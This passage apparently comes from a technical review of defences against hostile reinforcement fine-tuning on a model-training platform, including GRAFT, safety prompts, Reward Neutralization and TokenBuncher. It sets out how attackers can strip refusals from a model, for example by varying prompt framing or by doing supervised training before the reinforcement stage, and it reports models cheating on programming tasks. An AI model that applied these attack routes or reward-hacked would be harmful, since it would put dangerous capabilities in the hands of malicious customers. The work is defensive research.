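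In a larger test, they trained Qwen3-32B on recorded solutions to programming tasks. Half of the solutions cheated, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When prompted to cheat on new tasks, the GRAFT version did so in none of 99, compared with about 30% for the original model. This was a single run of supervised fine-tuning. As Ward and colleagues point out, a model that won't cheat when told to is also failing to follow instructions.

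Cheating that the monitor never flagged also disappeared, which is surprising because the reward for it still updated both adapters. Ward and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The model may have had no reason to discover other ways to cheat once it had an easy one. The unwanted-behaviour adapter may have already made the other kinds of cheating likely, leaving the wanted-behaviour adapter less to learn from them. Or the unwanted-behaviour adapter may have absorbed most of the update because it already contained relevant features. They consider their evidence for the last two explanations limited.

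If the first explanation is correct, a hostile customer could exploit it. In the puzzle, every successful way of cheating earned the same reward, but a customer could give higher rewards for harm that the classifier misses, which would push the model toward that harm. If the classifier flagged nothing, GRAFT would become ordinary training with two adapters, and deleting one would remove only part of what the model had learned.

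GRAFT suits a careless customer better, because the flaw in that customer's grader isn't aimed at the platform's classifier. Even then, the reinforcement experiments were narrower than a commercial service, covering only models with up to 8 billion parameters, tasks with a single answer, and monitors that followed simple rules. If the model starts writing only flagged answers, it has no examples of the wanted behaviour to learn from. The platform would also have to hold both adapters and delete one before the customer could download anything, which Tinker's current interface doesn't support.

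GRAFT lets the model become harmful during training, while both adapters are active. A remote grader receives everything the model writes, so a malicious customer could collect harmful answers throughout the job, even if the finished model refused every request. To prevent this, the platform would have to withhold flagged answers from the grader, and it would then have no customer score for them.

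### Adding the platform's own safety prompts

Because the penalty misses changes in the model's behavior on prompts outside the job, the platform could mix its own dangerous requests into every job and score the answers itself, giving refusals 1 and compliance 0. It would not send these prompts to the customer's grader. Most work on mixing in safety data concerns supervised fine-tuning, and there seem to be no published tests of the reinforcement version against a hostile grader.

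The closest reinforcement-learning evidence comes from the practice task in GRAFT. In the six simpler settings, this was the customer's own task with a penalty on flagged answers. When Ward and colleagues removed the practice task, performance on the intended task fell to almost nothing in two settings and below the original model's in a third. On the arithmetic puzzle, removing it made no significant difference. These results cover only task performance, so they show only that practice in the final configuration can preserve a skill.

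GRPO learns from differences in score between answers to the same prompt, which limits how much safety prompts can help. While the model refuses every time, all its answers score the same, so the prompts have no effect until it has started to comply. If the model always complies, the platform has no refusals to reward, which is probably also why Liu and colleagues' attempt at repair failed. The platform's prompts therefore help mainly when the model refuses only some of the time, and they would have to counteract the damage from the customer's prompts faster than it accumulates.

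Written examples of refusals avoid both problems, because the model can learn from them regardless of how it currently answers. Wang and colleagues' repair of GPT-4o suggests that a few examples may have a large effect, though that model had also learned its bad behaviour from examples. The platform could add refusal examples to a reinforcement job as a supervised term in the loss. It would still have to choose the topics, and too many refusals could make an honest customer's model refuse harmless requests.

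## Preparing models to resist hostile rewards

KL penalties, corrected scores and safety prompts work only while the platform controls the training. A platform can also change the model before fine-tuning so that a hostile grader has nothing to select among its answers to harmful requests. This change stays in the weights, so it could still help after a customer downloads them.

### Why equal rewards stop learning

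Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request four times and a hostile grader scores each refusal 0. GRPO computes an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation, plus a tiny constant that training programs add to avoid dividing by zero. Every score here equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. GRPO's loss multiplies each answer's log-probability by its advantage, so the group produces no update. The same would happen if the grader gave every refusal a 7.

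Under standard GRPO, the scores have to be exactly equal to prevent an update, because dividing by their spread turns even a difference of 0.01 into a full-strength one.

Nearly equal scores help more when training doesn't divide by the spread. For that case, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that

size of the expected gradient for a prompt ≤ 6 × L × γ × σ^(2/3)

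where L is the answer's length in tokens, γ measures how strongly the weights affect the scores of possible next tokens, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's answers. Making σ 1,000 times smaller lowers this limit by a factor of 100.

They also compared training times in a simplified linear model. Reinforcement learning time grows at least as fast as 1/σ², while supervised training time grows only about as fast as ln(1/σ). If one answer in 10,000 scores 1 and the rest score 0, σ is 0.01, and the two times are 10,000 and 4.6, leaving out constants. Razin and colleagues regarded the slowness of reinforcement learning as a problem for honest developers, but it helps a platform that wants an attack to fail.

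Identical answers protect the model even better than equally useless ones. If all the answers in a group are the same text, their advantages all multiply the same log-probability. Those advantages sum to zero, so the update is zero even if the grader scores the copies differently.

### Reward Neutralization

In *Fight Fire with Fire*, independent researcher Wenjun Cao (2025) proposed making refusals equally useless to an attacker. Ordinary refusals often contain explanations or suggestions that a hostile grader can reinforce. In one of Cao's examples, a model under attack first refused outright, then refused but added harmless tips, and by the twentieth step gave harmful instructions.

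Cao's method, Reward Neutralization, uses GRPO to remove the tips in advance. Its reward function gives the highest scores to short refusals and penalises explanations and technical details, even in refusals. Each kind of harm needs separate training on 60 to 80 prompts. Cao prepared three models against biochemical hazards and cybercrime, then attacked them with 20 new prompts for each subject. The table shows the harmfulness scores, from 0 to 10, of ordinary and prepared models.

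| Model | Before attack | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, prepared | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prepared | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Ministral-8B, ordinary | 0.3 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Ministral-8B, prepared | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

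No prepared model scored above 2, which is a large improvement. But the theory predicts no learning at all, and only Ministral-8B's scores fit that. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.1 to 2.0 between steps 50 and 200, so it might have kept rising in a longer attack. After 185 steps, one prepared model answered a dangerous request with a garbled fragment, "As a responsible Bulletin Premiere Saved." Cao counts this as a success because it contains nothing harmful, but a model that had received no updates would presumably still refuse in normal English.

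Cao argues that prepared models earn consistently low rewards whatever reward function the attacker chooses. This can't be true of every grader, since any two differently worded refusals can receive different scores. A grader could favour longer refusals, for example, and start rewarding harmful content once the answers had become more varied. Cao tested only graders that reward harmful detail directly. The paper doesn't report how the preparation affects performance on ordinary tasks, or whether prepared models refuse harmless chemistry questions.

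### TokenBuncher

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TokenBuncher*, try to make the answers themselves nearly identical. They measure variety by entropy, which for the next token is

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens and p is each one's probability. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99.99% and the other 0.01%, it is about 0.001.

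Low entropy slows learning because an update changes a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If the model already chooses a token 99.99% of the time, the token's score hardly changes, whatever its advantage. Feng and colleagues prove that the gradient is at most C × √H if the model is still close to its reference. Here H is the entropy, and C depends on the largest reward, the KL penalty and the network.

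This guarantee has two weaknesses. Reducing the entropy from 0.69 to 0.001 lowers the limit by a factor of only about 26. The proof also treats an answer as a single choice, whereas the method measures average entropy per token. A 200-token refusal that averages 0.01 per token has a total entropy of 2, the same as a choice among about seven equally likely answers.

TokenBuncher prepares a model with 200 steps of GRPO on a mixture of 10,000 harmful prompts and 800 harmless ones. On harmful prompts, the reward is the negative of the average entropy, so the most predictable answers score highest. On harmless prompts, the reward penalises any departure from the original model. The entropy reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is a refusal, so the method presumably relies on earlier safety training to have made refusals the most likely answers.

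Feng and colleagues first tried minimising the entropy directly, without reinforcement learning. This reduced Qwen2.5-7B's harmful score (the percentage of answers that a judge model classifies as harmful) after an attack only from 79% to 42%, because the model's answers to unfamiliar harmful prompts still varied. Using entropy as a reward worked better, probably because the model tries out a wider range of answers during training.

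Even when a refusal is almost certain, harmful words may still be the next most likely, so an attack that weakens the refusal could lead the model to produce them. The method's other component, the Token Noiser, addresses this by training the model to give the preferred token 99% of the probability and spread the other 1% at random over the rest of the vocabulary. Such an attack then mostly amplifies random tokens, and the model produces gibberish.

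### Rewards compared with examples

Before testing the defence, Feng and colleagues compared reinforcement attacks with supervised ones on the same two processors. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column covers questions about dangerous knowledge, reworded to make the malicious purpose explicit. The unattacked model probably scored low on these questions more because it refused to answer than because it didn't know the answers.

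| Attack | Harmful answers | School mathematics | Dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 89% | 15% |
| Supervised, low learning rate | 30% | 88% | 30% |
| Supervised, medium learning rate | 66% | 33% | 52% |
| Supervised, high learning rate | 68% | 49% | 12% |
| Reinforcement | 79% | 89% | 65% |

As in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the reinforcement attack removed more refusals than the supervised attack and did less damage to other abilities. Feng and colleagues conclude that supervised attackers face a strict trade-off between removing refusals and preserving other abilities, but this is less clear for Ministral-8B. At the lowest learning rate, the supervised attack raised the model's share of harmful answers from 20% to 69%, while its school mathematics score rose by about one point and its score on a second mathematics test fell by about three. With the reinforcement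 attack, the share of harmful answers reached 84%.

### Protection and its costs

TokenBuncher protected three models against attacks using four reinforcement learning algorithms. In all 24 combinations of model, algorithm and test set, fewer than 2% of the defended model's answers were harmful after the attack, compared with 43% to 86% for undefended models. With four earlier defences, designed for supervised attacks, 27% to 86% of answers were harmful. Defended models also answered fewer questions about dangerous knowledge correctly after an attack than undefended models did before one.

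One of the four algorithms, REINFORCE++, compares each answer with the whole batch instead of with other answers to the same prompt, so equal scores for one prompt don't cancel if other prompts score differently. TokenBuncher still worked, which suggests that low entropy protects a model even when the equal-reward argument doesn't apply.

Ordinary performance suffered little. Across three tests of mathematics and general knowledge, the largest loss was 2.6 percentage points, and some scores improved. Measures of creativity hardly changed. The models' compliance with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell by 2.4 to 3.2 points.

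Honest customers could still train a prepared Qwen2.5-3B. It learned an arithmetic puzzle from examples and school mathematics from rewards at about the same pace as the original model. When the researchers attacked the model after this training, it gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time.

TokenBuncher leaves the model's responses varied on these tasks. But the authorised security laboratory wants to train the model on requests for exploits, which the preparation may well have covered. If so, the laboratory's grader would have as little variation to select from as a criminal's would. To serve such a laboratory, a platform would have to keep an unprepared version of the model for vetted customers.

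### How learning can restart

A single compliant answer makes the rewards unequal, and GRPO then strongly reinforces that answer. Feng and colleagues tried several ways to restart learning in a prepared Qwen2.5-7B. Without the preparation, the standard attack produced 45% harmful answers on HarmBench and 79% on StrongREJECT.

| Attack on the prepared model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
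| Standard | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 500 steps | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 16 answers per prompt instead of 4 | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| More random sampling, worst of four settings | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Extra reward for varied answers | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Prompts with very unfamiliar framing | 13.5% | 14.1% |
| The same, after further preparation | 0.5% | 0% |

Changing the prompts was the only attack here that clearly weakened the defence. Further preparation that included some of the unfamiliar prompts restored it. But this works only for prompts the platform has thought of, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how varied those prompts are.

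Reward Neutralization may be more vulnerable because Cao prepared models for only two subjects. Russinovich and colleagues weakened refusals on many unrelated subjects with a single prompt, so an attack using a subject the model wasn't prepared for might also weaken refusals on the subjects it was prepared for, though Cao doesn't test this.

Neither method protects against a grader that rewards wrong answers to ordinary questions about health or cars. The platform can't make answers to those questions uniform without preventing honest customers from improving them.

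### Supervised training before the attack

Razin and colleagues' results suggest an easier way to get around both defences. On a question-answering task where rewards hardly varied, they tried higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied answers, but none raised the training reward above the 0.10 reached with default settings. Supervised training before the reinforcement stage raised the final reward to 0.54. Supervised training with only 40% of the steps and 1% of the labelled inputs still achieved 96% of that result.

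An attacker could similarly train a model on harmful examples until it complies often enough for a grader to reward. Feng and colleagues tested this on their defended model with up to 2,000 steps of supervised training, followed by 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The model became more harmful, but its mathematics scores fell. The scores fell much more steeply when they added part of SEAM, another defence, which is meant to ruin a model's general abilities during supervised training on harmful examples.

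That addition could make the model less capable for honest users. Applied on its own, the full version of SEAM reduced Qwen2.5-7B's school mathematics score from 89% to 36% before any attack. Feng and colleagues also concede that an attacker willing to accept a less capable model can still make it sound harmful.

A platform can block this route by generating all the answers itself and not letting customers apply rewards to a model they have already trained on examples. Tinker lets customers submit their own text and choose the advantages, so they can reinforce a harmful answer that a prepared model would almost never produce, which amounts to supervised training.

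### What outside tests suggest

No other group appears to have published tests of either defence. Huang and colleagues compare Bait only with undefended training, so it is unclear whether preparation works better than probing the grader.

The closest outside evidence comes from *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), which tested six other defences built into models before release. Feng and colleagues had also compared two of these with TokenBuncher. The attack used 9,000 harmful examples and ran for 3,375 steps. Testing each defence on four models at three learning rates gave 72 defended runs.

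Harmfulness rose in all 72 cases, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528. The best result came from applying a defence called VAA to the model Zephyr, whose harmfulness then never exceeded 0.07. However, the defended Zephyr was less capable from the start, scoring 0.43 on general tasks compared with 0.66 for the undefended model.

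Zloczower and colleagues argue that such defences fail because the defender must commit to a design before the attacker decides how long to train. A defence built around small weight changes or a short simulated attack stops working once training goes further. Their attacks were all supervised, so the results don't show that TokenBuncher would fail against a longer reinforcement attack. But they suggest that 500 steps is a modest test for a model whose weights an attacker can keep.

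### Slowing an attack or bounding its result

Suppose an attacker samples 384 answers per step, as in Huang and colleagues' simulations. If the model complies once in 10,000 answers, the first compliant answer should appear after about 26 steps. If preparation reduces the rate to one in 10 million, the expected wait rises to about 26,000 steps.

If a service limits jobs to 1,000 steps, each job would then have about a 4% chance of producing even one compliant answer. Over 20 jobs the chance rises to 54%, so the platform would need to count all of a customer's jobs toward one limit. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train without a step limit.

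Preparation therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't limit how harmful the model can eventually become. Feng and colleagues' theorem doesn't provide that limit either, because it bounds only the size of one update while the model is near its starting point. Once compliant answers are common enough to earn rewards regularly, entropy rises and the theorem allows larger updates.

A properly implemented KL penalty limits how far the trained model can end up from the reference model, and preparation could make that limit much more useful. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, a hostile grader could raise the rate of harmful answers from 1 in 10,000 to 69%. If the reference is a prepared model that gives harmful answers only once in 10 million, the same penalty keeps the rate to about 0.2%.

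No one seems to have published a test of this combination. The platform would have to control the updates, and it couldn't rule out much higher compliance rates on prompts that the preparation didn't cover.
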